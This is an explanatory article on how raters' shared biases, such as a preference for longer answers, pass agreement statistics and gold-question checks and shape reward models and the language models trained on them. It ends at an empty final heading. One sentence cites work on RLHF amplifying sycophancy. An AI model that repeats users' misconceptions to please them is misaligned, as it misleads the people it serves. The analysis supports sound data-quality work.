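# Detecting systematic bias in reward model training data: what agreement statistics and quality checks can and cannot show

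## How preference labels train a reward model, and how labels go wrong

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models need such scores because nobody has found a formula for "helpful" or "well judged". People find it much easier to compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the record of that pick is called a preference label. A reward model trained on enough labels can score responses that no person has read, and developers use these scores to train the language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

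Preference labels come from raters, who may be people or, increasingly, AI models. Companies that buy labels try to check the raters' work by measuring how often they agree, mixing in questions with known answers, and repeating comparisons to see whether a rater makes the same choice again. These checks catch careless raters and those who judge differently from the rest, but they can miss a bias that most raters share. Raters with the same bias agree with one another and repeat their choices, so they can pass every check. The reward model then learns their bias along with everything else in the data, in a way that depends on how choices are converted into scores.

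### From choices to scores

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert reports that AI-generated labels do about as well as human ones in academic work, yet the leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

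In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert describes how a rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks a preference on a scale, commonly five points with a tie in the middle, sometimes eight points with no tie. Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, developers often keep only which response won. The winner may be incorrect, because it only has to be preferred to the other response. The buyer and vendor agree beforehand on a long instruction document full of corner cases, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from later ones, because the early batches are used to calibrate the raters.

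To get from these wins and losses to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap in score into a probability p. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Its inverse is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the gap in score equals the log-odds of the choice.

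Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. If raters prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, the total penalty is smallest when A scores ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, higher than B. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the penalty unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

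In that example, the fitted model reproduces the 80% whatever the reason for it. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this more generally. Bradley–Terry training brings the model's choice probabilities as close as it can to those in the data, and if some set of scores reproduces them exactly, the best fit does too. This holds whether or not the raters were right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, including that preferences are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects, and notes that these are often violated in practice.

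### Three kinds of error

A label can be wrong only relative to some standard, which we call the target. We assume the buyer has stated the target in advance. For example, it might be the response that a well-informed user would find more accurate and useful after reading both in full. Labels can differ from the target in three ways.

Random errors occur when annotators misclick, skim a paragraph, or choose between two responses that are nearly tied. These errors don't consistently favor one kind of response, so they average out as more labels are collected.

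Individual rater bias is one person's consistent preference, such as a dislike of bullet points. Collecting more labels from the same rater only repeats the bias, but adding raters helps because someone else is likely to favor bullet points, and in a large, mixed group these biases roughly cancel.

Shared bias occurs when most raters in a pool depart from the target in the same direction. A pool is a group of raters with the same recruitment, instructions, interface and working conditions. Collecting more labels or adding more raters from the same pool will not remove the bias, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out.

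The distinction matters for training because a reward model's input doesn't include who gave each label. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, write each rater's bias as a shared mean plus an individual deviation, and prove that a single model of responses can learn the mean but not the deviations. They tested this with sixty simulated raters whose biases they had set. The raters voted on responses signed with first names, and all three classes of rater favoured women's names. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the Bradley–Terry model through the language model, without a separate reward model. Training raised the share of responses that the smaller of their two main language models signed with a woman's name from half to 96%. A correction with one bias parameter shared by all raters removed most of the shift, and adding a separate parameter for each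 rater changed the resulting rates by only about 0.01.

Opposing biases among raters do not always cancel out. In the same experiment, one class of twenty raters, a third of the pool, leaned against the racial group whose names the other forty favoured. Their opposition weakened the signal in the votes, but DPO still pushed the favoured names from 52% to 99%.

### A running example

It helps to have one set of raters on whom to try every procedure. Let the raters compare pairs in which one response is longer than the other. Length here is a cue, meaning a feature that may sway raters apart from quality. In an aligned pair the longer response is also the better one. In a conflict pair the longer response is the worse one. A rater picks the better response with probability

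σ(q + βc),

where q is the quality gap between the two responses, β is the strength of the shared bias towards length, and c is +1 on aligned pairs and −1 on conflict pairs. Ordinary pairs have q = 1, half of them are conflict pairs, and β is 1.5. Apart from the bias, the raters make their slips independently.

The table gives the share of correct labels and the share of correct verdicts when five raters judge each pair by majority vote.

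| Pairs | One rater, no bias | One rater, β = 1.5 | Majority of five, no bias | Majority of five, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 73% | 92% | 88% | over 99% |
| Conflict | 73% | 38% | 88% | 28% |
| All ordinary pairs | 73% | 65% | 88% | 64% |

The bias lowers overall accuracy from 73% to 65%, a drop that a buyer could easily attribute to a hard batch. Raters look excellent on aligned pairs, where the bias happens to push them towards the right answer, but do worse than chance on conflict pairs. Using five raters instead of one raises the unbiased pool's accuracy from 73% to 88%. It doesn't improve the biased pool's accuracy, because the extra votes make the conflict pairs worse by about as much as they improve the aligned ones.

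The numbers in the running example are invented, but a β of 1.5 is not wildly large. In MultiPref, a public dataset with about 31,000 judgments from 227 human raters, Ferrara and colleagues found that raters preferred a clearly longer response (at least one and a half times as many words as the other) about 73% of the time, or at log-odds of 0.99. In the running example, the longer response wins 77% of the time. A β of roughly 1.2 would reproduce the MultiPref figure if length and quality were unrelated in that dataset, which is a generous assumption.

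### Reliable is not the same as right

In the terms of measurement theory, the biased raters have reliability but lack validity. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) defines reliability as the consistency of an instrument and validity as its correctness relative to a desired standard. Artstein compares a mercury thermometer that varies by 0.1 °C with an infrared one that varies by 0.4 °C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but in direct sun it will consistently give the wrong air temperature.

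Even careful raters can give consistent labels that measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that validity has to be addressed before the question of how to combine labels. In their best example, a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This rater will give the same answers next week and may sincerely hold those preferences. But if the buyer meant emotional support or practical advice, the labels measure something other than what the buyer asked for. They conclude that consistency checks alone cannot detect this.

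### Who decides that it is a bias?

The example so far assumes that length has no value. A reader might object that people often like longer answers for good reasons, such as covering the exception or showing the working. Ferrara and colleagues concede that in their own data "a longer answer is sometimes the better one". This is a strong objection, and collecting more votes cannot answer it.

Subtracting any amount from every rater's bias towards length and adding it to the true value of length leaves every choice probability unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine how biased raters are relative to one another, provided enough of them have judged pairs in common, but do not determine the level of bias common to them all. They call the choice of that level a normative decision.

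Suppose the buyer's target in the running example does value length, by exactly 1.5. The raters are then free of bias, and in the pairs that looked like conflict pairs, the longer response is better by half a point. Their accuracy on the same labels rises from 65% to 77%. So anybody who claims to have found a bias in preference data should state the target they used, and should have written it down before looking at the data. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased could settle the common level. The arithmetic seems right to me, but we would already need a target to know that those raters are unbiased.

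### How a small shift reaches the language model

A bias far weaker than the one in the example can still matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) traces such a bias from the labels to the finished model. The paper is about raters who work under strain, but its derivation holds for any bias that raters share.

If raters would normally split evenly between two responses, but a fifth of the labels come from raters in a shifted state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the first, the average probability of choosing the first response rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53. Averaging more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of 0.53 more precise.

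If the reward model fits the pair exactly, the gap between the two scores moves from ln(0.50 / 0.50), which is zero, to ln(0.53 / 0.47), which is about 0.12. That change is trivial on a single pair, but if the same lean recurs across thousands of prompts, training consistently pushes the reward model to score one style of response above another.

The last step is optimisation. Developers rarely let a language model chase reward without restraint. Most implementations, Lambert notes, subtract a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution has a simple form:

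new probability of a response = reference probability × exp(r / λ) / Z,

where Z just makes the probabilities add up to one. Divide the formula for one response by the formula for the other, and Z drops out. An extra 0.12 in the reward gap therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(0.12 / λ). With λ = 1 that is a factor of 1.13, hardly visible. With λ = 0.1 it is 3.3, and with λ = 0.05 it is 11. The weaker the penalty, the more a three-point lean in the labels turns into a habit of the model.

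The same steps give worse results for the raters in the running example. A reward model that fits their labels perfectly scores the better response 2.5 higher than the worse one on aligned pairs but 0.5 lower on conflict pairs, so it prefers the longer, worse response there. Being longer always adds 1.5 to a response's reward, which multiplies the odds of a longer response by 4.5 even at λ = 1.

These factors describe an ideal optimum, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their parameter values illustrative. In real training, how strongly labels favour a feature is a poor predictor of how much the model's behaviour changes. In MultiPref, responses with Markdown formatting won about as often as longer ones did, with log-odds of 0.98 and 0.99 respectively. Yet when Ferrara and colleagues trained a small model on those labels with DPO, its answers grew by 96 tokens (words or pieces of words)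 from a base of 289, while its use of Markdown rose by less than the variation between training runs.

### A common shift is not a correlation

Shared bias shifts the average, while correlation between raters makes the average less precise without shifting it. The two tend to occur together, and people often describe shared bias as "correlated raters". Correlation reduces precision because a thousand correlated raters provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones, and the design effect measures this loss. In the derivation above, the shift of 0.03 is the same whether or not the raters are independent.

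Two hypothetical vendors each have 10,000 raters, and each rater judges one pair of equally good responses. At the first vendor, the raters work independently and each picks the longer response with probability 0.53. Their average will land very close to 0.53, with a standard error of half a percentage point. At the second vendor, the raters work in ten offices. A shared influence in each office moves its raters' probability of picking the longer response ten percentage points above or below 0.50, with equal chance. The expected average is 0.50, but the standard error is about three percentage points, so this vendor can easily report 0.53 too. Adding offices would bring the second vendor's average back towards 0.50, but the first vendor's bias would remain however many raters it added.

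A shared bias is easy to confuse with correlated errors because it can produce them. Errors are correlated when different raters make them on the same items more often than chance would produce. In the running example, two raters' mistakes are concentrated on the conflict pairs, so both get a pair wrong 20% of the time, compared with the 12% expected by chance at their error rate. But mistakes are also concentrated on hard pairs, even without bias, so correlated errors are a reason to look for a shared bias but far from proof of one.

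### Where shared bias comes from

Anything that influences most of the raters in a pool can bias their labels in the same direction. Instructions that emphasise thoroughness, for example, may teach every rater to reward length. The interface could also introduce bias. Ghafouri and colleagues point to decades of behavioural research in which the wording of a question and the order of the options changed people's answers, and Lambert remarks that little research has examined how small interface changes affect raters.

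A few vendors supply much of the labelling work and often hire in particular regions, which narrows the pool of raters. These raters also share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that long hours, pressure and distressing material change which responses raters prefer, perhaps increasingly as a session goes on. Their evidence comes mostly from content moderation, and they present the effect on preference labels as a hypothesis to test.

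Raters' shared beliefs can also bias the labels. If most raters share a user's misconception, they will favour the response that repeats it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this route to sycophancy. Better instructions may not help much because, as Lambert observes, the criteria given to raters often don't address a preference for agreement. Raters who consult the same AI tool before choosing can also bring its preferences into the labels, even if the raters themselves are very different from one another.

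## What agreement statistics show and what they miss

Buyers usually send at least some of their pairs to two or more raters and measure how often the labels match. If raters with the same instructions often choose differently, something is wrong with the raters, the instructions or the question. But high agreement does not rule out such problems. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call agreement a prerequisite for valid labels, but warn that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

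### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, Ao, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the average over every pairing of raters. Some of this agreement is luck, since two people tossing coins will match half the time. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for luck:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

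Ae is the agreement expected if the raters chose at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40, so Ae is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35.

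Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between two labels for the same item, and De is the average distance between any two labels in the data, regardless of item. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ, which gives an alpha of 0.34 for the utterances above. On a five-point preference scale, the distance can be the squared difference, so neighbouring points have a distance of 1 and opposite ends have a distance of 16. Weighted kappa also weights disagreements by distance. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits large labelling projects.

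Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, while alpha pools the labels from all raters. The two rarely differ much in practice, but Artstein and Poesio illustrate the difference with stock analysts. An optimist and a pessimist will agree less often than two like-minded analysts, but their advice deserves more confidence when they do agree. Raters from a single pool are closer to the like-minded pair, so they may agree because they share a bias.

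Chance correction matters most when one label is very common. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an AI system should use remembered user preferences, includes a check in which two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgments. Their labels were so lopsided that chance would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was −0.01. Preference labels seldom have this problem if the buyer shuffles the order of the responses. Each rater then picks the first response about half the time, so expected agreement (Ae) is about 0.5 and kappa is about 2Ao − 1, where Ao is the observed agreement.

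Agreement can look mediocre partly because raters differ on when to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers excluded one rater, alpha was 0.47, and 63% of the remaining disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When both raters picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68.

### Where 0.67 and 0.8 came from

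Many researchers treat an agreement coefficient of 0.8 as the mark of good data and 0.67 as the lowest tolerable value. Both thresholds come from content analysis, in which researchers sort passages of text into categories and then look for relationships between the categories. Klaus Krippendorff remarked in a 1980 textbook that correlations between two variables coded this way tended to be insignificant when the agreement coefficient alpha was below 0.8. In 1996 Jean Carletta brought the rule to computational linguistics, describing values above 0.8 as good reliability and values from 0.67 to 0.8 as allowing "tentative conclusions".

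Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 boundary very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) still defends an alpha of 0.68 as above the threshold for tentative conclusions. Other researchers use Landis and Koch's more generous 1977 scale, which labels values from about 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". Researchers can therefore describe an alpha of 0.7 as substantial agreement or as enough only for tentative conclusions, depending on which convention they cite.

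Neither convention was designed for training a model on the labels. Krippendorff's rule also required the disagreements to look like random noise, but most users dropped that condition.

### The running example

For unbiased raters, agreement rises with accuracy. If each rater independently picks the better response with probability p, kappa is (2p − 1)². The unbiased pool, with p = 0.73, has a kappa of 0.21, and its raters would have to be right 95% of the time for kappa to reach 0.8.

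The table shows what happens when the shared bias towards length, β, grows and everything else stays the same.

| Bias β | Accuracy of one rater | Longer response wins | Agreement between two raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 61% | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 77% | 69% | 0.39 |
| 2.6 | 57% | 90% | 83% | 0.67 |
| 3.25 | 54% | 95% | 90% | 0.80 |

The running example's bias of 1.5 raises agreement from 61% to 69% and kappa from 0.21 to 0.39, but lowers accuracy from 73% to 65%. A pool of raters with more than twice that bias would meet the 0.8 standard because nearly all of them would choose the longer response, even though their labels would be barely more accurate than chance.

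The general reason is that agreement formulas use only the raters' labels, not the correct answers. If we swap which response counts as correct on some of the labelled pairs, every right label on those pairs becomes wrong and every wrong label becomes right. The labels themselves don't change, so percentage agreement, kappa and alpha stay the same. On the conflict pairs, for example, the biased raters are right 38% of the time and agree on 53% of pairs, but raters who were right 62% of the time would also agree on 53%. A rater's agreement with their own earlier answers has the same limitation, and models that infer accuracy from agreement need an extra assumption to distinguish the two cases.

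The agreement rate limits how accurate the labels can be. When two raters disagree about which of two responses is better, exactly one of them is wrong. The biased pool's raters disagree on about 31% of pairs, so their average accuracy must be between about 15% and 85%. That range is wide enough that the raters could still share a bias.

Kappa also depends on how the analyst codes a choice. The figures above use "first" and "second". Recoding the same choices as "longer" and "shorter" leaves agreement at 69%, but two raters who each pick the longer response 77% of the time would agree on 65% of pairs by chance. Kappa therefore drops from 0.39 to 0.13, while the unbiased pool stays at 0.21. Recoding needs no new labels and is worth doing, although a drop shows only that raters lean towards longer responses, which may be better. It is a simple form of what measurement theorists call a discriminant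 validity check, which tests whether labels correlate with something they are not meant to capture. The practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) did not report making such checks.

Annotators can agree without being accurate for reasons other than length. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement, as can tight deadlines that encourage superficial judgments. James adds that groups of similar experts may agree while amplifying the biases they share.

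### Errors with a pattern

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested what a given kappa means for machine learning. Carletta had imported the 0.8 rule twelve years earlier but now argued against it. Because nobody knows the true labels of real data, they simulated 3,000 samples, each with one feature and one of five labels, and corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder. They then trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted samples and measured its accuracy on the other 1,000 against both the coder's labels ("observed" accuracy) and the true ones ("real" accuracy). They repeated this for eight strengths of relationship between feature and label, with 200 levels of coder error for each.

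When the coder made random mistakes, low kappa did little harm. The network's real accuracy was higher than its observed accuracy, because it didn't reproduce those mistakes and its correct answers were counted as errors wherever the coder was wrong.

In the other condition, the coder overused the least common label. The network learned this overuse along with the true relationship, and because the test labels had the same overuse, predictions that reproduced it counted as correct. Observed accuracy was therefore higher than real accuracy when kappa fell below a threshold. That threshold was about 0.55 when the true relationship was very strong. For moderate and strong relationships, the inflation occurred at kappa values that researchers commonly tolerate, and for a weak one it could occur even above 0.8. A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels from its own raters is the same kind of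 observed accuracy.

A bias that all raters share is harder to detect than the one in the simulation. Reidsma and Carletta computed kappa by giving a second simulated coder the same number of mistakes on a separate copy of the data. The two coders overused the same label but on different items, so their bias produced disagreement and lowered kappa. If both had made the same mistakes on the same items, kappa would have been 1 and the network would have learned the error just as well.

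Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, objects that the simulation used synthetic noise. He argues that it proves agreement can fail to predict whether learning succeeds, but not that this happens in real annotation. The objection was fair, and no single dataset settles it, but there is now a real case in which panel members agree well with each other and still measure something different from what experts measure.

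SummEval is a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that each crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's average correlated at only 0.01 to 0.07 with the experts' average. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with which of the 16 systems had written the summary, so they would be little help to a developer comparing systems.

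Agreement statistics did not reveal the difference between the panels. Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts in their first round, so a buyer choosing by alpha would have hired the crowd. The experts reached 0.71 only in a second round, after seeing one another's scores, so their ratings were no longer independent. Narayanan says that the panels are not interchangeable but does not claim that the experts are right. The ratings are scores for single summaries, not preference labels, and Narayanan does not train a reward model on them.

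### Looking at the disagreements

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in the items on which two coders disagree. If the disagreements are noise, one coder's label on those items should not help to predict the other's. This test is useful with five possible labels, but when raters choose between two responses it cannot show whether their disagreements are random, because whenever one rater has picked the first response, the other must have picked the second.

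For preference labels, the buyer can learn more by checking whether the direction of disagreement follows a cue such as length. The buyer takes the pairs on which two raters disagree and counts how often the first rater chose the longer response. In the model of the running example, if the raters have length biases β₁ and β₂ and are equally sensitive to quality, quality cancels out. The log-odds that the first rater chose the longer response are then exactly β₁ − β₂, on both aligned and conflict pairs. If the first rater has a bias of 1.5 and the second has none, the first would choose the longer response in 82% of their disagreements.

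Between two raters who both have a bias of 1.5, the split is 50–50. The test measures how raters differ, not what they have in common. Ferrara and colleagues proved the same limit for votes in general. The test is still better than a single kappa because it shows which cue divides the raters and which way each leans.

### What happens when buyers keep only the agreed pairs

People often discard the pairs on which raters disagree. This works very well with unbiased raters. Keeping only the pairs on which two such raters agree cuts the error rate from 27% to 12%, but it also removes 39% of the data.

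With the biased raters, it improves the headline figure and makes the bias worse:

| | All labels | Pairs on which two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Error, all pairs | 35% | 28% |
| Error, conflict pairs | 62% | 73% |
| Labels favouring the longer response | 77% | 89% |
| Conflict pairs as a share of the data | 50% | 38% |

In conflict pairs, the better response is the shorter one, so raters disagree on them more often. The filter therefore discards 47% of conflict pairs but only 14% of aligned ones, removing examples that could have taught the reward model that longer responses are not always better.

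If one rater picks a response with odds of 3 to 1, two raters who agree have picked it with odds of 9 to 1. Squaring the odds doubles the log-odds, so a reward model that fits the filtered labels adds 3 points for length instead of 1.5. With a penalty of λ = 1, this multiplies the odds of a longer response by 20 instead of 4.5. The reward for quality doubles too, so a developer could undo the change by doubling λ. The buyer would then have discarded 31% of the pairs they paid for without changing how much length counts relative to quality.

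Real filters are more elaborate. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia built a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first helpfulness scores were far apart. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best, and the vendor removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. The team then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which large differences remained. Together, these steps removed about half of the annotations. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 and then to 0.79, although some of the first increase came from clearer guidelines.

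Keeping only the three closest of five ratings can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five raters each pick between two responses by coin toss, at least three must pick the same one, so the three ratings kept always agree and kappa is 1. The inflation must be far smaller in HelpSteer2, which used a five-point scale and averaged only 3.4 raters per sample, but a kappa computed after such filtering partly reflects the filtering itself.

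The filter also removes pairs on which some raters resisted the longer response. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted a sample of disagreements from the unfiltered labels of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref by cause. Length was the most frequent cause in both, contributing to 44% of the sampled disagreements in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref. Outright errors in the responses contributed to 24% and 14%. Much of the disagreement that a buyer would filter out as noise is therefore a difference of taste.

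Training results suggest that the level of agreement affects a reward model's accuracy, but that the highest agreement doesn't produce the best model. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of summaries. One set had the highest agreement available, one had the lowest, one had a spread of levels, and one was random. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was the least. Against SummEval's expert ratings, the high-agreement model had a rank correlation of 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.35 for coherence, while the model trained on the spread had 0.35 and 0.54. Gooding and Mansoor think raters agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on such pairs risks learning superficial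 signs of quality. The result is only suggestive, because they studied a single task and their random set was close to the spread.

In a workshop study, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether the format of the question affects agreement. Thirty-three graduate students judged 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students judging each pair. Each student compared the two responses directly and, at another time, scored them one by one. The two formats produced almost equal agreement, with kappas of 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for preferences inferred from the scores. Removing the most disputed pairs raised these to 0.64 and 0.61.

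But the same student often gave different preferences in the two formats. Kappa between formats was 0.50, and filtering raised it only to 0.56. The pairs that students disagreed about also tended to differ between formats. Filtering made the students look much more consistent with one another but did little to make the two formats measure the same thing.

### Agreement levels in published preference data

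Early work on summarisation found modest agreement. According to Gooding and Mansoor, annotators in a 2020 OpenAI study agreed on 72% of comparisons overall, and the researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest.

More recent figures range widely. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data with language models, reports agreement of nearly 80% between people. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers text, images and other media, reports an alpha of 0.70 after removing 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs and credit it partly to a filter like the one in HelpSteer2. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI systems for dementia carers, people compared 400 pairs of responses and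 reached an alpha of 0.59.

| Data | Agreement between people | Selection before the final figure |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, in Zhang and colleagues | weighted kappa 0.27 | none |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, in Zhang and colleagues | weighted kappa 0.39 | none |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | kappa 0.40, then 0.64 | disputed pairs removed for the second figure |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3, 2025 | weighted kappa 0.89 | three closest ratings kept, disputed pairs removed |
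| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 2026 | alpha 0.59 | none reported |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 2026 | alpha 0.47 | one of six raters removed |

These numbers are not strictly comparable, since weighting, ties and the difficulty of the pairs affect them. The highest figure comes from heavily filtered data, and agreement on unfiltered human preferences is mostly well below 0.67. The biased pool in the running example, at 0.39, would look normal among these figures.

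AI judges agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP*, language models agreed on more than 90% of pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev found weighted kappas mostly above 0.8 between pairs of small models, but the models agreed much less with people. They interpret the high agreement between models as a possible sign of bias and lack of diversity. Checking the models against human labels helps, but errors that a model shares with people count as successes. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that this limits every test that uses human labels as its reference.

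### What agreement is good for

Agreement statistics are good for finding raters who differ from the rest. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell when a new annotator joined. The new annotator found stigma in 67% of items, compared with 30% and 25% for the two returning annotators. The researchers found the cause simply by comparing annotators in pairs and counting how often each used the label.

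*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out a rater whose agreement with the other five was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among those five. Artstein describes a similar outlier and warns that being different does not make an annotator worse. In the running example, the outlier can be the better rater. If one unbiased rater joins the biased pool, the newcomer agrees with the others on 57% of pairs, while they agree with each other on 69%. A vendor who dismisses raters for low agreement would dismiss the newcomer, who is the only one right 73% of the time.

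Low agreement can also expose unclear instructions. Annotators for *COBIAS* (2024) judged whether context was relevant to a statement, and their initial kappa was −0.08. One of them had answered yes to 96% of items, and interviews showed that the annotators understood "context" differently. Two new annotators with a shared professional background reached 0.71 after calibration. The higher kappa doesn't show that their labels were correct, because calibration that taught both annotators the same mistake could produce equally high agreement.

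Comparing how often each annotator used a label can help diagnose why they disagree. In *BAIT* (2026), which covers cognitive biases in news, one annotator marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. They apparently had different thresholds for the same bias, which a clearer rule might fix. If their totals had been similar but they had often marked different articles, the problem would probably have been harder to fix.

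A single overall figure can hide an unreliable part of the data. Artstein reports a project in which four people rated a chatbot's replies with an alpha of 0.79. Alpha was also 0.79 for on-topic replies, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up about half the data. Buyers should therefore calculate agreement separately for different kinds of prompt. In the running example, kappa is 0.72 on aligned pairs and 0.06 on conflict pairs. That contrast would reveal the bias, but a buyer who could sort the pairs this way would already know the right answers.

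Buyers can, however, group the raters and compare agreement within and between groups. Suppose half the pool has the bias of 1.5 and half has none. Agreement across the whole pool is 61%, the same as if nobody were biased, but it is 69% within the biased half, 61% within the unbiased half, and 57% between the halves. For any two groups, the average within-group agreement minus the between-group agreement equals the mean squared difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing a given response. Here that is 0.08. It would be zero if the groups had the same probabilities on every pair, even if they shared a bias.

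A gap between groups does not show which one is closer to the target. Artstein describes a study in which people judged how likely a diagnosis was from phrases such as "possible early pneumonia". Readers with medical training took these phrases to mean a higher likelihood than other readers did. Artstein sides with the doctors because doctors had written the notes for other doctors to read, not because of how well they agreed.

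## Questions with known answers

Agreement statistics only compare raters with one another. To check whether raters are right, a buyer needs pairs of responses where someone has already decided which is better. Buyers mix these pairs, called gold questions, into ordinary work. An entry test gives candidates similar questions before paid work begins. An attention check is a question so easy that anyone who reads it will get it right.

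These checks usually miss a bias that annotators share, because buyers pick questions too clear-cut for the bias to affect the answers, and because the people who write the correct answers may have the same bias. Both problems can be remedied, but only with answers that don't come from more judgments of the same kind.

### How buyers use gold questions

An expert answers a set of questions to make a key. The buyer then secretly mixes these questions into the raters' work and compares each rater's answers with the key. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) notes that the difficulty of the questions needs some care, because workers easily spot a question that is too easy, while a wrong answer to a very hard one is poor evidence that the worker was careless.

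Systems differ in how they treat workers who fail gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes one system in which one of every four questions was gold. The system warned workers with low accuracy to reread the instructions and blocked them if they didn't improve. The gold was visible, meaning that workers learned whether they had answered correctly, so the questions also served as training.

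Buyers can also pay a bonus to annotators who do well on questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a contract that combines this bonus with base pay for everyone in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They recommend test questions with highly certain answers and the same format as ordinary work. To test this, they gave 90 annotators either real preference pairs of this sort or pairs with an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". They then compared annotators who got every test question right with those who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in accuracy on the remaining pairs when the test questions were real preference pairs.

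Suppose a buyer in the running example inserts 20 gold questions with a quality gap of q = 4 and requires at least 16 correct answers. An attentive, unbiased rater gets 98% of such questions right and almost always passes. Someone who clicks at random passes 0.6% of the time. A rater who reads half the pairs and guesses on the rest passes 38% of the time, or about 11% of the time if the buyer asks 100 questions and requires at least 80 correct answers.

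### How many to insert

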